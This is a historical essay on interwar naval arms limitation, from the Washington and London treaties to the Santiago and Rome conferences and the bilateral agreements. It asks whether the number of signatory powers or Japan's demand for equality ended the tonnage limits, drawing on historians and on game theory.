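All five governments agreed to restrict new submarines to 2,000 tons and 5.1-inch guns, although each could have three larger ones. They also accepted rules for attacks on merchant ships and agreed to begin no new capital ships before 1937, though France and Italy could build the replacements the Washington treaty allowed them. But only the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan accepted the tonnage limits in the table, and they could exceed them if construction by any other country threatened their security.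 France had more than 80,000 tons of submarines throughout the life of the treaty, about 50% more than any of the three was allowed.

### The French and Italian dispute over parity

Italy would accept any total, however low, provided that no other continental European country had more. In practice this meant equality with France. The French objected that they had an Atlantic coast and a large empire to defend as well as the Mediterranean. In an article that U.S. Naval Institute Proceedings summarised in 1927, the French politician Henry de Jouvenel complained that equal fleets would give Italy superiority in the Mediterranean, because its interests were concentrated there.

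France had accepted equality in battleships, which it did not intend to build, but it planned to build cruisers and submarines. In late 1929 the French Senate considered a formula that calculated naval needs from a country's territory, coastline and sea routes. Britain scored 10, the United States 4.2, France 3, Japan 1.6 and Italy 1. Like the British formula based on merchant shipping, it favoured the country that produced it, since it implied that France needed a navy three times the size of Italy's.

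France and Italy first tried to settle the matter between themselves. The French foreign minister, Aristide Briand, and the Italian ambassador began talks in Paris on 19 November 1929 and gave up on 17 December. Italy proposed to wait for the French figures and then claim the same amount. The dispute was no easier to resolve between two parties than it would be among five.

At London, France submitted a programme that would bring its navy to 725,000 tons by 1936. Briand would not reduce it until Italy submitted its own figures, but Italy would ask only for whatever France received. MacDonald suggested that the French work out their needs as if Italy did not exist. André Tardieu, the French premier, reluctantly agreed, on condition that Britain and the United States put pressure on Rome. French newspapers then published the plan, which angered Italians so much that the British and American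 ambassadors there advised against approaching Mussolini.

Britain, the United States and Japan could not ignore the dispute between France and Italy, because Britain wanted a navy as strong as the French and Italian navies combined. If France and Italy built ships to compete with each other, Britain would want more ships, the United States would want to match Britain, and Japan would claim a proportional increase. The dispute therefore threatened the cruiser settlement between Britain and the United States, although neither cared much whether Italy had parity with France.

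France offered to accept a smaller fleet in return for a British promise of help in the Mediterranean, and an American one if possible. This might have solved the French problem, as the freeze on Pacific bases had helped to solve the Japanese one in 1922. But MacDonald would not go beyond Britain's existing obligations to the League of Nations, and Hoover feared that the Senate would reject any treaty that came with a guarantee. Hoover told a British diplomat that the American public would rather spend $500 million to match an enlarged British fleet than guarantee French security.

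On 9 April the French said they must have at least 240,000 tons more than Italy. The next day the Italian foreign minister, Dino Grandi, repeated that Italy would accept nothing less than equality. That night the heads of the delegations agreed that Britain, the United States and Japan would limit their smaller ships without France and Italy.

### How far the type of ship decided who had to agree

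Adding smaller warships to the talks did not greatly increase the number of parties that mattered. At least twelve countries could build submarines, but the governments at London did not need promises from Finland or Norway, whose few submarines could do little beyond their own coasts. The consent of France and Italy, which had both signed in 1922, became harder to obtain because the talks now covered ships that they wanted to build.

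Britain, the United States and Japan reached an agreement despite France and Italy's refusal, but they had to accept limits that might not last if France and Italy built quickly. Limits on a weapon therefore do not require the consent of every country able to build it. A country's refusal matters when it can build enough of the weapon to change what one of the participants needs, as France could with Britain.

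In the table, the second column lists countries whose yards built the type between the wars or could have done so.

| Type of ship | States able to build it | States bound by 1930 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | The five treaty powers and very few others; the peace treaty restricted Germany | Five | Limits on totals and on each ship; a pause in new building until 1937, with exceptions for France and Italy |
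| Heavy cruisers | The five, and Spain with British help | Five on the size of each ship, three on totals | No agreement in 1927; separate totals for three navies in 1930 |
| Light cruisers | At least nine, including Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden | Five on the size of each ship, three on totals | No agreement in 1927; Britain accepted a fleet of fifty cruisers of both types in 1930 |
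| Destroyers | At least nine | Three | Totals for three navies; France and Italy free to build |
| Submarines | At least twelve; the peace treaty barred Germany | Five on the size of each submarine, three on totals | No abolition; equal totals for three navies, with a larger French force outside them |

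## Could the treaties be extended to the other navies?

In September 1922 the Assembly of the League of Nations discussed applying the Washington principles to navies outside the treaty. Brazil objected, and its president, Epitácio Pessoa, told his delegates to refuse any limit too low to defend some 7,000 kilometres of coast, which he said the existing fleet was far too small to do. The Assembly compromised by calling for a conference that would give special attention to countries without an adequate navy, such as Brazil, and to new countries, such as Poland (Garcia 2003, *A diplomacia dos armamentos em Santiago*). The League had therefore conceded before any talks began that some countries might deserve more ships than they had.

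### Santiago, 1923

Argentina, Brazil and Chile owned five of the thirteen modern capital ships outside the treaty. Argentina and Chile had limited their navies before. In 1902, nearly bankrupt from a naval race, they promised to buy no warships for five years. Garay (2012), in *Las carreras armamentistas navales entre Argentina, Chile y Brasil (1891-1923)*, explains that their bankers, Barings and Rothschild, pressed for a settlement, and that Argentina gained naval superiority in return for recognising the Pacific coast as Chile's sphere of influence. Brazil was not part of the agreement, and when it ordered battleships, the Argentine Congress renounced the agreement in 1908. Argentina and Chile both ordered battleships soon afterwards.

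Chile put naval and military spending on the agenda of a conference of American republics that opened in Santiago in March 1923. It first proposed that every country cut its spending "in equal proportion". Brazil's navy was smaller than Chile's or Argentina's, with 59,193 tons of warships against 79,528 and 108,375, and Brazil did not want to make that ranking permanent. Hughes, who chaired the preparatory meetings in Washington, replaced the phrase with "a just and practicable basis", which was vague enough for Brazil to accept.

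The Brazilian foreign minister, Félix Pacheco, then tried to reduce the number of parties. He invited Argentina and Chile to meet Brazil in Valparaíso in January, because most of the other republics had no stake in battleships. The Argentine president, Marcelo de Alvear, declined because he thought smaller countries would see the meeting as an alliance of the strong against the weak. Argentine newspapers attacked Brazil's suggestion that a fleet should be in proportion to the coast it defended. One of them, *La Razón*, preferred to base fleet size on the value of foreign trade, which would have given Argentina the largest navy. Relations worsened in December, when the Argentines learned that an American naval mission was on its way to reorganise the Brazilian fleet.

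At Santiago the three governments discussed an equal ceiling on capital ships. Because their fleets differed in size, the level of the ceiling determined who could add a ship. Argentina had two battleships totalling 54,000 tons, Brazil had two totalling 42,000, and Chile had one of about 28,000. The table shows how many tons each country could have added under each proposal.

| Ceiling for each country (tons) | Proposed by | Argentina | Brazil | Chile (approximate) |
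|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55,000 | Argentina | 1,000 | 13,000 | 27,000 |
| 66,000, for 1923–28 | Chile | 12,000 | 24,000 | 38,000 |
| 80,000, for five years | Brazil | 26,000 | 38,000 | 52,000 |
| 90,000, for 1928–33 | Chile | 36,000 | 48,000 | 62,000 |

Brazil wanted room for one new ship of 35,000 tons, the Washington maximum. Chile had privately suggested a ceiling of 80,000 tons, and the Brazilian delegate, Afrânio de Melo Franco, had answered that he would rather see the conference fail than accept terms that harmed Brazil's defence. A few days later he proposed the same figure. Argentina's proposed ceiling of 55,000 tons would have ruled out the new Brazilian ship. The Chilean president, Arturo Alessandri, proposed a ceiling that would start at 66,000 tons and rise to 90,000, but Brazil would have had to wait five years for a ship of full size, while Chile could have ordered one at once.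 Argentina rejected the plan, and Melo Franco advised his government against it. The Argentine delegate said he wanted no agreement that would increase his country's naval spending. The ceilings of 80,000 and 90,000 tons would indeed have left room for another battleship in each of the three navies.

Only three governments were really bargaining at Santiago, so the failure is weak evidence about the difficulty of large conferences. The delegate of Honduras proposed leaving the details to the three. Afterwards Alvear suggested secret talks between Argentina and Brazil alone, arguing that Chile would complicate them. Melo Franco would not conclude anything without telling the Chileans, and the idea went no further. A Chilean general had hinted that his country would side with Brazil in a war against Argentina, so Brazil risked losing a possible ally by leaving Chile out.

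### Rome, 1924

The League's naval experts met in Rome in February 1924 to prepare for a larger conference. According to TIME, sixteen powers discussed ten navies that the Washington treaty did not cover. The experts began with the rule that Hughes had used in 1921, existing strength. They met in private, so the figures come from newspapers, and the newspapers disagree. Papers Past's *Conference on Naval Strength* (1924), a report from a London correspondent, gives these results:

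| Country | Reported request and outcome |
|---|---|
| Sweden | Accepted its existing 60,000 tons |
| Netherlands | Asked for an increase and received 26,000 tons |
| Denmark | Asked for an increase and received 18,000 tons |
| Norway | Asked for an increase and received 16,000 tons |
| Greece | Asked for equality with Turkey and received it |
| Spain | Asked for 105,000 tons and received 80,000 |
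| Argentina, Brazil and Chile | 80,000 tons each, provided that Argentina agreed |
| Soviet Union | Asked for 490,000 tons; the conference declined to set a figure |

Spain claimed 105,000 tons, exactly enough for three ships of 35,000 tons, so it may have wanted to replace each of its three small battleships with one of the maximum size, as France had wanted to in 1921. *Naval Conference* (Hawera & Normanby Star, 1924), which carried a Reuter cable, reports that Spain was offered 83,000 tons and that its delegate withdrew because he could not win support for 105,000. The organisers still announced that the conference had been unanimous.

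The South American figure was the one Brazil had wanted at Santiago. Brazil and Chile were to begin building 35,000 tons of new battleships three years later, while scrapping some old ships, even though the meeting's original aim was to hold navies at their existing strength.

The Soviet government made the largest claim. The London correspondent reported its argument that Russia faced four seas and needed a fleet in each, or it would be weaker than Sweden in the Baltic. Reuter reported that it claimed 400,000 tons and demanded that the Baltic and the Dardanelles be closed to all warships. Warshipsresearch's *Soviet Union wanted to have larger tonnage for building battleships* (2016), which summarises a Dutch-language newspaper of the time, also gives 400,000 tons, compared with the 110,000 that the conference was prepared to allow. This was well above Japan's Washington ceiling of 315,000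 tons, although the Soviet navy had only four modern battleships.

The Soviet demand about the straits was more reasonable than its demand for tonnage. If foreign fleets could not enter the Baltic or the Black Sea, the Soviet Union would need fewer ships to defend its coasts there, much as Japan could accept a smaller fleet once the United States had agreed not to fortify Guam. But a treaty signed at Lausanne in 1923 had just opened the Dardanelles to foreign warships, and the naval experts had no authority to change it. The larger conference they were preparing for never met.

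### Why the talks produced larger claims

In 1921 the American, British and Japanese governments had battleships under construction and wanted to stop paying for them. Most of the smaller navies had nothing to cancel. Armando Burlamaqui, a Brazilian naval officer and congressman, argued that Brazil could not limit its armaments because it had none to limit. Since a low limit would have saved such a country no money, it made sense to ask for a higher one than it could afford to fill, in case it wanted the ships later.

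Basing limits on existing strength was also less acceptable to these countries. It had suited the three leading navies because each had just built heavily. In 1924 it would have held the Soviet Union to what remained of its fleet after a revolution and a civil war, and Brazil to ships older and smaller than those of its neighbours.

A tonnage ceiling also ranked a country's navy publicly against others. Garay argues that Argentina, Brazil and Chile had bought battleships largely because they believed a strong navy would raise their standing in the world. Governments that believed this could hardly treat an official tonnage as a technical matter. The London correspondent noted the irony that Spain's allocation was equal to those of South American republics, two of which it had once ruled.

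Rank mattered most between neighbours. Greece asked for whatever Turkey had, the Soviet delegate compared his fleet with Sweden's, and Argentina judged every proposal by what it would let Brazil build. A concession to one country gave its neighbour grounds for a new claim. Hughes had faced the same problem over the *Mutsu*, but he had to adjust only three navies, which were already being compared. The experts at Rome had several regional rivalries to settle at once, and no authority to offer a base agreement or an alliance in exchange for a lower figure.

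The five treaty powers lost little from these failures. Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Spain and the Soviet Union began no new battleships in the 1920s, mainly because they could not afford them. A treaty based on the Rome figures would have permitted more battleships than these countries built without one.

### Rules for building and selling ships

The Washington treaty's rules on shipyards limited outsiders without needing their consent, because most of them bought their largest ships abroad. In the text printed by the UK Foreign Office, Article XV applies these rules to every type of warship that the treaty limited. A British or Italian yard could build a cruiser for Argentina only if it displaced no more than 10,000 tons and carried no gun above 8 inches. An aircraft carrier for an outsider could not exceed 27,000 tons, although each party could build two of 33,000 tons for itself.

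Article XVIII banned the signatories from transferring warships to foreign navies, so an outsider that wanted a battleship could no longer buy a cheaper used one from them and had to pay for a new one. The United States had sold two old battleships to Greece in 1914, when Greece was competing with Turkey. After 1922 the American, British and Japanese navies had dozens of surplus capital ships. Without this article, they might have recovered some of the cost by selling them to countries such as Greece or Brazil, which would have enlarged those countries' fleets.

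These rules were easier for outsiders to accept than a ceiling would have been. They set no total or ranking, and a country with enough money could still order a ship almost as powerful as any the parties could build. Controls on exports of advanced computer chips are usually harsher, because the exporting country lets its own firms have the chips it denies to the buyer.

The rules covered complete ships built in the parties' territory, but not plans, guns, armour or engineers sent abroad, so Spain could build heavy cruisers in its own yards with British help. The treaty also had no effect on what countries outside it could build unaided.

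Suppliers could also use their influence informally. In May 1924 the head of the American naval mission in Brazil recommended a ten-year programme that included 70,000 tons of battleships and 60,000 tons of cruisers. Hughes called it "very disturbing" and warned that Argentina and Chile would have to respond with programmes of their own. He said he would rather withdraw the mission than take responsibility for the plan. The mission removed every tonnage figure from its recommendations. Garcia notes that Brazil carried out none of its major naval plans in the 1920s, for political and financial reasons, so the American objection may not have been decisive.

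### Agreements between two governments

Greece and Turkey reached a more modest agreement than the one the experts had attempted at Rome. In the late 1920s Turkey repaired its damaged battlecruiser, and Greek politicians argued over whether to acquire a battleship to match it. On 30 October 1930 the two governments signed a protocol in Ankara alongside a treaty of friendship. Each promised to give the other six months' notice before ordering, buying or building a warship, so that they could discuss it before a race began. The protocol set no tonnage limits, so neither government had to accept a lower rank. But the two countries had already settled their main dispute, over the property of refugees, and might have avoided a naval race without the protocol.

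Britain and Germany did agree on a ratio. By 1935 Germany was openly rearming, despite the limits in the peace treaty, and on 18 June Britain accepted a German fleet of up to 35 percent of the British Commonwealth's total tonnage. The *Exchange of notes between the United Kingdom and Germany* (1935) describes the main purpose of the talks as preparing for a general conference on naval limitation. When Germany renounced the agreement in 1939, the British government replied that its terms had expressly made it permanent (*Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum*, reproduced by WW2DB).

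Germany could accept a low ratio because it was still far more than the peace treaty allowed. Britain got a ceiling on the German fleet before that fleet had grown large. The two reached agreement quickly, partly because they left out France, which had the most reason to object. Germany's 35 percent of Britain's Washington ceiling came to 183,750 tons of capital ships, slightly more than the 175,000 allowed to France. At Washington, Hughes had to make a concession to get France's signature. In 1935 Britain avoided having to do the same by dealing with Germany alone, but this angered the French government, whose cooperation it still wanted.

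### The London treaty of 1936

The next general treaty dropped the ratios. The United States, France and the members of the British Commonwealth signed it in London on 25 March 1936, after Japan had left the talks over its demand for equal totals. Italy took part to the end but refused to sign while Britain and France were applying sanctions against it over its invasion of Ethiopia. The treaty's terms, as published by HM Stationery Office, limit each ship and set no total for any navy:

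- Capital ships could displace up to 35,000 tons and carry 14-inch guns, or 16-inch guns if any of the Washington powers refused the lower figure by April 1937. Japan refused.
- Until 1943 nobody could begin a capital ship smaller than 17,500 tons, a cruiser larger than 8,000 tons, or any cruiser with guns above 6.1 inches.
- Aircraft carriers could displace up to 23,000 tons and submarines up to 2,000.

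The second rule left a range between 8,000 and 17,500 tons in which no party would build a cruiser or a capital ship. Duff Cooper, the British navy minister, explained the rule's purpose to Parliament in July 1937. According to Hansard (1937), the official record of debates, he feared that some country would build very powerful cruisers and call them small battleships.

The parties also agreed to exchange their building plans. In the first four months of each year, every party had to tell the others how many ships of each type it intended to build. At least four months before laying a ship's keel, it had to give them the ship's tonnage, dimensions, speed, engines and guns. It could not begin a ship it had not announced. Under the Washington treaty, governments had reported a new ship only once they had authorised it or begun work. Duff Cooper thought advance notice would reduce suspicion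 and surprise, though he admitted it relied on governments to tell the truth. The bill he was introducing gave the Admiralty power to enter British shipyards for information, but the new treaty gave no party a right to inspect another party's shipyards.

Limits on individual ships were easier to extend than ratios. Poland could accept the same maximum battleship as Britain without admitting that it was a lesser power, and no neighbour could complain that Poland had received a larger share. These limits also won wider acceptance partly because they restricted countries much less, leaving each free to build as many ships as it liked. A. V. Alexander, who spoke for the Labour opposition, told Parliament that the treaty was "mostly paper". British naval spending rose from an average of about £55 million a year between 1923 and 1934 to £105 million in 1937. The six largest naval powers together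 were spending £354 million, up from £191 million three years earlier.

### Germany, the Soviet Union and the smaller navies

Only countries covered by the 1930 London treaty could join the 1936 treaty, which in practice meant Italy and Japan. To include other countries, Britain negotiated separate agreements with much the same terms. It began with Germany and the Soviet Union, and delayed ratifying the 1936 treaty until both had agreed.

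The Manawatu Standard's *Naval Agreements* (1937) reports that Germany would sign only if the Soviet Union accepted a similar agreement. Their fleets faced each other in the Baltic. If Germany alone had signed, it would have disclosed its plans and limited its ships while the Soviet navy remained free to build larger ones in secret. The Soviet Union had the same difficulty with Japan, which had accepted no limits and disclosed nothing. Britain therefore had to address Soviet concerns about Japan before Germany would sign. It negotiated with Germany and the Soviet Union at the same time and signed both agreements on 17 July 1937.

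The Soviet Union obtained an exemption for its Far Eastern fleet until it reached an agreement with Japan. It did not have to disclose ships it built and kept there. According to Papers Past's *Naval Agreements*, it could exceed the treaty limits on ship size only if Japan or another power in the Far East did so first, and it had to notify Britain before starting such a ship. It could not move the ship to the Baltic or the Black Sea, where it would have threatened Germany or Turkey. The exemption let the Soviet Union respond to Japan while keeping it bound by its promises in Europe. At Rome the Soviet delegate had asked for a huge total to cover four seas, whereas a separate agreement could deal with one of those seas on its own terms.

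Another Soviet exception did affect Germany. The Soviet navy had already decided to arm new cruisers with 7.1-inch guns, and Duff Cooper said it lacked the equipment to switch to 6-inch guns. Britain allowed it up to seven of these ships. Germany was entitled to five heavy cruisers under the 35 percent ratio, but in 1935 it had privately promised to build only three as long as no other country began any more. The Soviet cruisers ended that promise, though Germany said it would still not build the other two unless special circumstances arose, and that it would notify Britain first. Governments still compared their terms when they negotiated in pairs, but Britain could deal with this objection by an exchange of letters instead of reopening the whole treaty.

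Both agreements came into force on 4 November 1937 (The Press, *Naval Agreement Ratified*, 1937). In April 1938 Britain signed another with Poland, which a minister said followed the lines of the London treaty (Hansard, 1938). Maiolo's *Naval Armaments Diplomacy in Northern Waters* dates the agreements with the Scandinavian countries and Finland to 21 December. Italy joined the London treaty itself that month. Eleven governments, counting the British Commonwealth as one, had now accepted limits on the size of their warships, more than twice as many as at Washington. But the parties had already used an escalator clause to raise the limit for battleships, and only Germany among the eleven had a ceiling on its total tonnage.

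## Did the number of powers bring the treaties down?

The limits on total tonnage lapsed at the end of 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. The number of powers may have contributed to this, either because there were too few parties and navies outside the treaties forced those inside to build, or because there were too many and three rival navies are harder to balance than two. The main alternative explanation is that Japan's leaders no longer wanted limits and would have abandoned the treaty however many powers had signed it.

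### Japan's notice of withdrawal

Article XXIII of the Washington treaty, in the text printed by the UK Foreign Office, kept the treaty in force until 31 December 1936. It would continue after that unless a party had given two years' notice, and notice from any one of the five would end it for all. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, just in time to end the treaty on the earliest date allowed. The London treaty of 1930 was already due to expire that day.

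| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 December 1934 | Japan gives notice that it will end the Washington treaty |
| 15 January 1936 | Japan's delegates walk out of the London conference |
| 25 March 1936 | The United States, Britain and France sign a treaty without totals |
| 31 December 1936 | The Washington treaty and the 1930 limits expire |
| April 1937 | The gun limit for new battleships rises from 14 to 16 inches |
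| 1938 | The parties raise the maximum size of a battleship from 35,000 to 45,000 tons |

Japan therefore gave up the treaty more than a year before its delegates left the conference. The Anglo-German naval agreement and Italy's invasion of Ethiopia both came in 1935, too late to have influenced that decision.

### The escalator clauses

The 1922 treaty made little provision for a naval threat that arose later. A party that felt less secure could ask for a conference to amend the terms. The 1930 treaty added a quicker remedy, the escalator clause, which let the United States, Britain and Japan exceed their totals if another country's building threatened them. Under this clause, Article 21 (reprinted in Hall), a party had only to tell the other two how much it would add and why. The other two could then increase the same type of ship proportionately.

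If Britain had added 30,000 tons of destroyers to deal with French submarines, the United States could have added 30,000 tons too, and Japan about 21,000. French building would have led to 81,000 tons of new destroyers, most of them for two navies that French submarines did not threaten. Hall reports that Britain did not use the escalator clause against France and Italy, because it feared upsetting its balance with the United States and Japan. Britain and the United States used such clauses later, when they had already decided to rearm.

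The 1936 treaty had no totals to exceed, but it gave the parties several ways out of its other rules:

- If a country outside the treaty authorised or built an oversized capital ship, aircraft carrier or submarine, each party could exceed the limits as far as it thought necessary.
- If any country built so many light cruisers that a party felt threatened, every party could build cruisers of up to 10,000 tons instead of 8,000.
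- If circumstances changed in some other way, a party could depart from the building programme it had announced for that year.

Hall describes these as loopholes "big enough to steam a battleship through". After Japan's refusal raised the gun limit, the United States fitted 16-inch guns to two battleships it had designed for 14-inch ones. Britain kept the smaller guns on its new ships because changing guns would have delayed the ships by about eighteen months.

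The increase in battleship size followed in 1938, after Japan declined to say what it was building. It was working on the *Yamato* class, which Hall puts at 66,000 tons, and had denied rumours of a giant battleship in 1936. The other governments had to allow for what Japan might be building, so its silence was enough for them to loosen their limits.

### The case that the treaties covered too few navies

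Hall concludes that the collapse showed the weakness of a system that was "neither geographically nor technically comprehensive". In this account, the United States, Japan and Britain competed on the oceans, while Britain, France, Italy and later Germany competed in Europe. Because Britain belonged to both groups, a naval build-up in one could spread through Britain to the other.

This happened quickly in Europe in 1934. Germany's naval budget raised spending on items such as new ships by 90 percent. France responded by announcing another battleship of 26,000 tons, and on 11 June Italy announced two of 35,000 tons each. The Washington treaty permitted all three ships, but the Italian plan threatened Britain's hope of agreeing on smaller battleships. Britain tried and failed to talk Italy out of the plan, then tried to persuade France not to match it.

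France had reason to worry about its totals as well. It had about 700,000 tons of warships of all types, some 175,000 more than Italy. While Germany was still limited to 108,000 tons, France was slightly stronger than Italy and Germany combined. The 35 percent ratio that Britain accepted in 1935 would eventually allow Germany about 400,000 tons, and France would then have needed about 925,000 to match the two.

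The best evidence for Hall's view comes from talks between Britain and the United States in June 1934, six months before Japan gave notice. Britain returned to its earlier request for seventy cruisers, after accepting fifty in 1930. It also wanted another 50,000 tons of destroyers unless other countries reduced their submarines. The American delegates, who had come to propose a cut of about 20 percent in all navies, were "greatly surprised and shocked". By September, State Department officials had concluded that if increases were unavoidable, the United States would do better without limits. Britain wanted more ships partly because of European navies that the 1930 totals did not limit, so those navies were already causing disagreement between the two governments that had done most to set the totals.

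Japan's departure is harder to explain in this way. The Soviet Union was the obvious outsider for Japan to fear, and Hall thinks its freedom to build warships added to Japanese unease. But the Soviet danger lay mainly on the land border with Manchuria, where a war scare in late 1933 helped the Japanese army claim money that the navy wanted.

Japanese admirals worried mostly about the navy of the United States, which was a party to the treaty. By the end of 1933 Japan had built to within 600 tons of its 1930 limits, while the United States remained 157,280 tons below its own. In practice the two fleets were close to equal. But President Franklin Roosevelt had funded 32 new warships that summer, and in March 1934 Congress authorised another 102. The treaty allowed the United States to build all these ships, and once it had them, Japan would fall back to the lower ratio it had agreed to.

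Four of the American ships funded in 1933 were 10,000-ton cruisers with 6-inch guns, a type that no navy had yet built. The British Admiralty expected Japan to respond with larger cruisers of its own, which would force Britain to do the same. Britain asked the Americans to make the ships smaller and, when they refused, ordered two cruisers of 8,900 tons instead of a smaller type. All three countries were already parties to the treaties, so wider membership would not have prevented this increase.

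### The three-way problem

Another argument is that rivalry among three powers is unstable because each has to guard against the other two. Maurer and Maurer apply the history of the Washington treaty to nuclear competition among the United States, China and Russia, and call it "incredibly difficult" to balance several great powers' demands in one negotiation.

Suppose that navies A, B and C each insist on matching the other two combined. A must then be at least B + C, and B must be at least A + C. Adding these conditions together gives

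A + B ≥ A + B + 2C,

which is possible only if C is zero. The same reasoning applies to A and B, so the only solution is for nobody to have a navy. Put more simply, a fleet that matches the other two makes up half of all the tonnage, and three fleets cannot each be half.

If the three largest navies had started from their Washington ceilings and tried to meet this standard, their battleship tonnage would have had to grow as follows:

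| | Washington ceiling | Needed to match the other two | Needed after the others have built that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 840,000 | 1,890,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 840,000 | 1,890,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,680,000 |

If each of three navies builds to equal the other two combined, their total size doubles with each round of building. Two navies avoid this problem because each can match the other. Three can all be satisfied if each asks only to equal its strongest rival, but each must then trust the other two not to combine against it.

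No government asked for so much at Washington. The United States wanted equality with Britain and a clear lead over Japan, and Britain did not plan to fight the Americans and the Japanese together. The 5:5:3 ratio could therefore satisfy all three governments, though not all their admirals.

By 1934 the demands of Japan, the United States and Britain could no longer all be met. Japan wanted naval equality with the United States, and the United States wanted equality with Britain. Admiral Chatfield, the head of the British navy, wanted a fleet equal to Japan's plus that of the strongest European power. But if the first two demands were met, Britain's fleet would only equal Japan's.

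Britain had hardly any room for concessions. In 1935 Chatfield calculated that Japan's fleet was 64 percent of the British one. With Germany at 35 percent, the two together came to 99 percent, which Britain could just match. Allowing Japan even 70 percent would have raised the total to 105. France, at about 50 percent, was already too strong for Britain to match alongside Japan, so the plan depended on French friendship.

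The three-way rivalry also complicated the talks in London in the autumn of 1934. The British sought a compromise between the Americans and the Japanese, and met them separately. In November a British newspaper published one of their proposals to Japan, which angered the American government. British ministers then drew up another plan, under which Japan would stay near its existing ratio until 1942 and afterwards narrow the gap with Britain. They did not tell the Americans, who would have rejected it. All three delegations met together only once, on 19 December, to end the talks.

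But two powers were enough to produce a deadlock. The United States insisted on at least a 5:3 advantage over Japan, which would accept nothing less than equality. These demands would have been incompatible even if Britain had owned no warships. The same countries had also reached agreements in 1922 and 1930 despite the three-way problem, so something else must have changed. Maurer and Maurer themselves attribute the collapse to the Depression, American isolationism and the rise of Japanese militarists.

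### The explanation from Japanese politics

Japan's navy had been divided over the treaties since 1922. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, who accepted the 60 percent ratio at Washington, died the following year. His opponent, Vice Admiral Kato Kanji, led a faction that regarded the ratio as humiliating and dangerous. In 1930 the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, needed the emperor's help to get the London treaty approved. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, an attacker shot Hamaguchi six weeks after the approval, and he died of his wounds months later.

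Kato Kanji's faction then took control of the navy. In 1933 it forced out senior officers who had supported the London treaty. New regulations gave the naval staff responsibility for the size of the fleet, so the cabinet could no longer overrule the staff as it had in 1930. Kato wrote in the press that equality of armaments was "the prerogative of every independent nation". Hall reports that in June 1934 every officer ranked captain or above signed a petition to end the Washington treaty. A Japanese captain told the American naval attaché that delegates who accepted the existing ratio could not return to Japan to live.

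Japan's foreign policy had also changed. It had invaded Manchuria in 1931 and announced its departure from the League of Nations in 1933. A government that expected Britain and the United States to oppose its expansion in China had less reason to promise them a smaller fleet. But the treaties had served Japan rather well, because they froze Pacific bases and limited the United States, which could otherwise outbuild Japan. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that Japan's naval leaders did not recognise these benefits and wanted an arms race.

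Takahashi Korekiyo, the finance minister, recognised the danger. He said he would resist higher naval spending even if Japan left the treaties. Rebel soldiers murdered him on 26 February 1936. His death removed an important opponent of the naval build-up, but it came six weeks after the walkout and more than a year after Japan's notice, so it cannot explain either.

The admirals' view of the United States is less clear. Maurer and Maurer think the admirals doubted that American politicians would ever pay for a large navy. Hall describes alarm in Japan at the ships Roosevelt was already building. The two accounts are partly compatible, since past American restraint had given Japan near-equality and the new programme threatened to take it away. But Japan decided in the late summer of 1934, after Congress had authorised the 102 ships, so fear of a larger American navy probably mattered more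 than doubts that the United States would build one.

### Which explanation fits the evidence?

If Japan left because the treaties limited too few navies, it should have complained about the navies left out, and an offer to include them should have helped. If it left because of the three-way rivalry, an offer that eased Britain's part of the problem should have helped. If Japan's leaders had turned against limits altogether, neither offer would have made much difference.

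The order of events in 1934 supports the last explanation. By 7 September, before the London talks began in October, the Japanese government had asked the emperor to approve ending the treaty. At the talks, Japan proposed a "common upper limit", under which every navy could build up to the same total as Britain and the United States. It also wanted to abolish battleships, aircraft carriers and heavy cruisers, the ships an American fleet would need to cross the Pacific. Britain offered to recognise Japan's equal status if Japan voluntarily declared a building programme close to the old ratio, and explored a non-aggression pact. Japan refused "nominal equality" and gave notice while Britain was still looking for a compromise.

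The upper limit would also have applied to European navies, but the Japanese showed little interest in those navies. The captain who had spoken to the American attaché called the British Empire "already an old man". Japan wanted a different rank among the three largest navies, and no promise from France, Germany or the Soviet Union could have given it that.

The United States made it easier for Japan to leave. American officials did not want to change the ratio, and one senior diplomat wrote that they could view a cancelled conference "with equanimity". They expected to win a building race and to see Japan blamed for starting it. The U.S. Naval Institute adds that governments had stopped seeing cuts in naval spending as a way to restore prosperity. Roosevelt had paid for his first ships from a job-creation programme. A more flexible American government might have obtained a looser treaty,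 but only if Japan had accepted less than the equality its navy demanded.

The London treaties of 1930 and 1936 also suggest that the identity of the parties mattered more than their number. Britain, the United States and Japan accepted limits on total tonnage in 1930. The 1936 treaty also had three signatories, with France in place of Japan, but it set no such limits. Britain could risk a limit on its cruisers while France remained free to build, because it expected France to be a friend, or at least expected to find allies against France. The United States could not take the same risk with Japan, because its navy was preparing to fight Japan.

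Wider coverage might still have made the 1930 limits last longer in Europe, where French and Italian ships and then German rearmament put pressure on Britain. Wider coverage would probably not have kept Japan in the system. Once Japan had left, a treaty with fixed totals could have endangered the countries that kept to it. Hall thinks it was fortunate that Britain, France and the United States did not sign such a treaty in 1936, because it might have slowed their rearmament while Germany and Japan continued to build.

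## Why should more parties make an agreement harder?

The Japanese navy's demand for equality did more to end the limits on total tonnage than the number of governments that had signed them. Game theorists have nonetheless long held that cooperation becomes harder as a group grows. The political scientist Kenneth Oye, in *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), gives three reasons. A larger group has more to negotiate, is more likely to contain a member that cheats or misjudges the others, and finds it harder to punish a cheat without hurting everyone else. ("Anarchy" here means only that no authority stands above governments to enforce their promises.)

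These reasons matter only if every party prefers mutual restraint to a race among all of them. Oye calls the situation Deadlock if at least one party does not, and suggests checking for it first whenever governments fail to agree. The situation in 1934 was close to Deadlock, because Japan's navy preferred a race to any ratio the Americans would accept.

### Bargaining, recognition and punishment

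If every pair of parties has something to settle, n parties have n(n − 1)/2 settlements to reach. That is one settlement for two parties, 10 for five and 190 for twenty. Oye illustrates the difference with two crises. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, two governments had to find terms that would avoid a war. In 1914, several governments had to work out which of the others mattered, what each wanted and what terms might suit them all.

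Counting pairs of parties can overstate how much negotiation an agreement needs. By the end of 1938, eleven governments had accepted limits on the size of their warships. They formed 55 pairs, but one treaty among four of them and separate agreements between Britain and each of the other seven were enough to cover them all. A common rule, such as Hughes's use of existing strength as the basis for naval limits in 1921, also reduces bargaining until a government asks for an exception.

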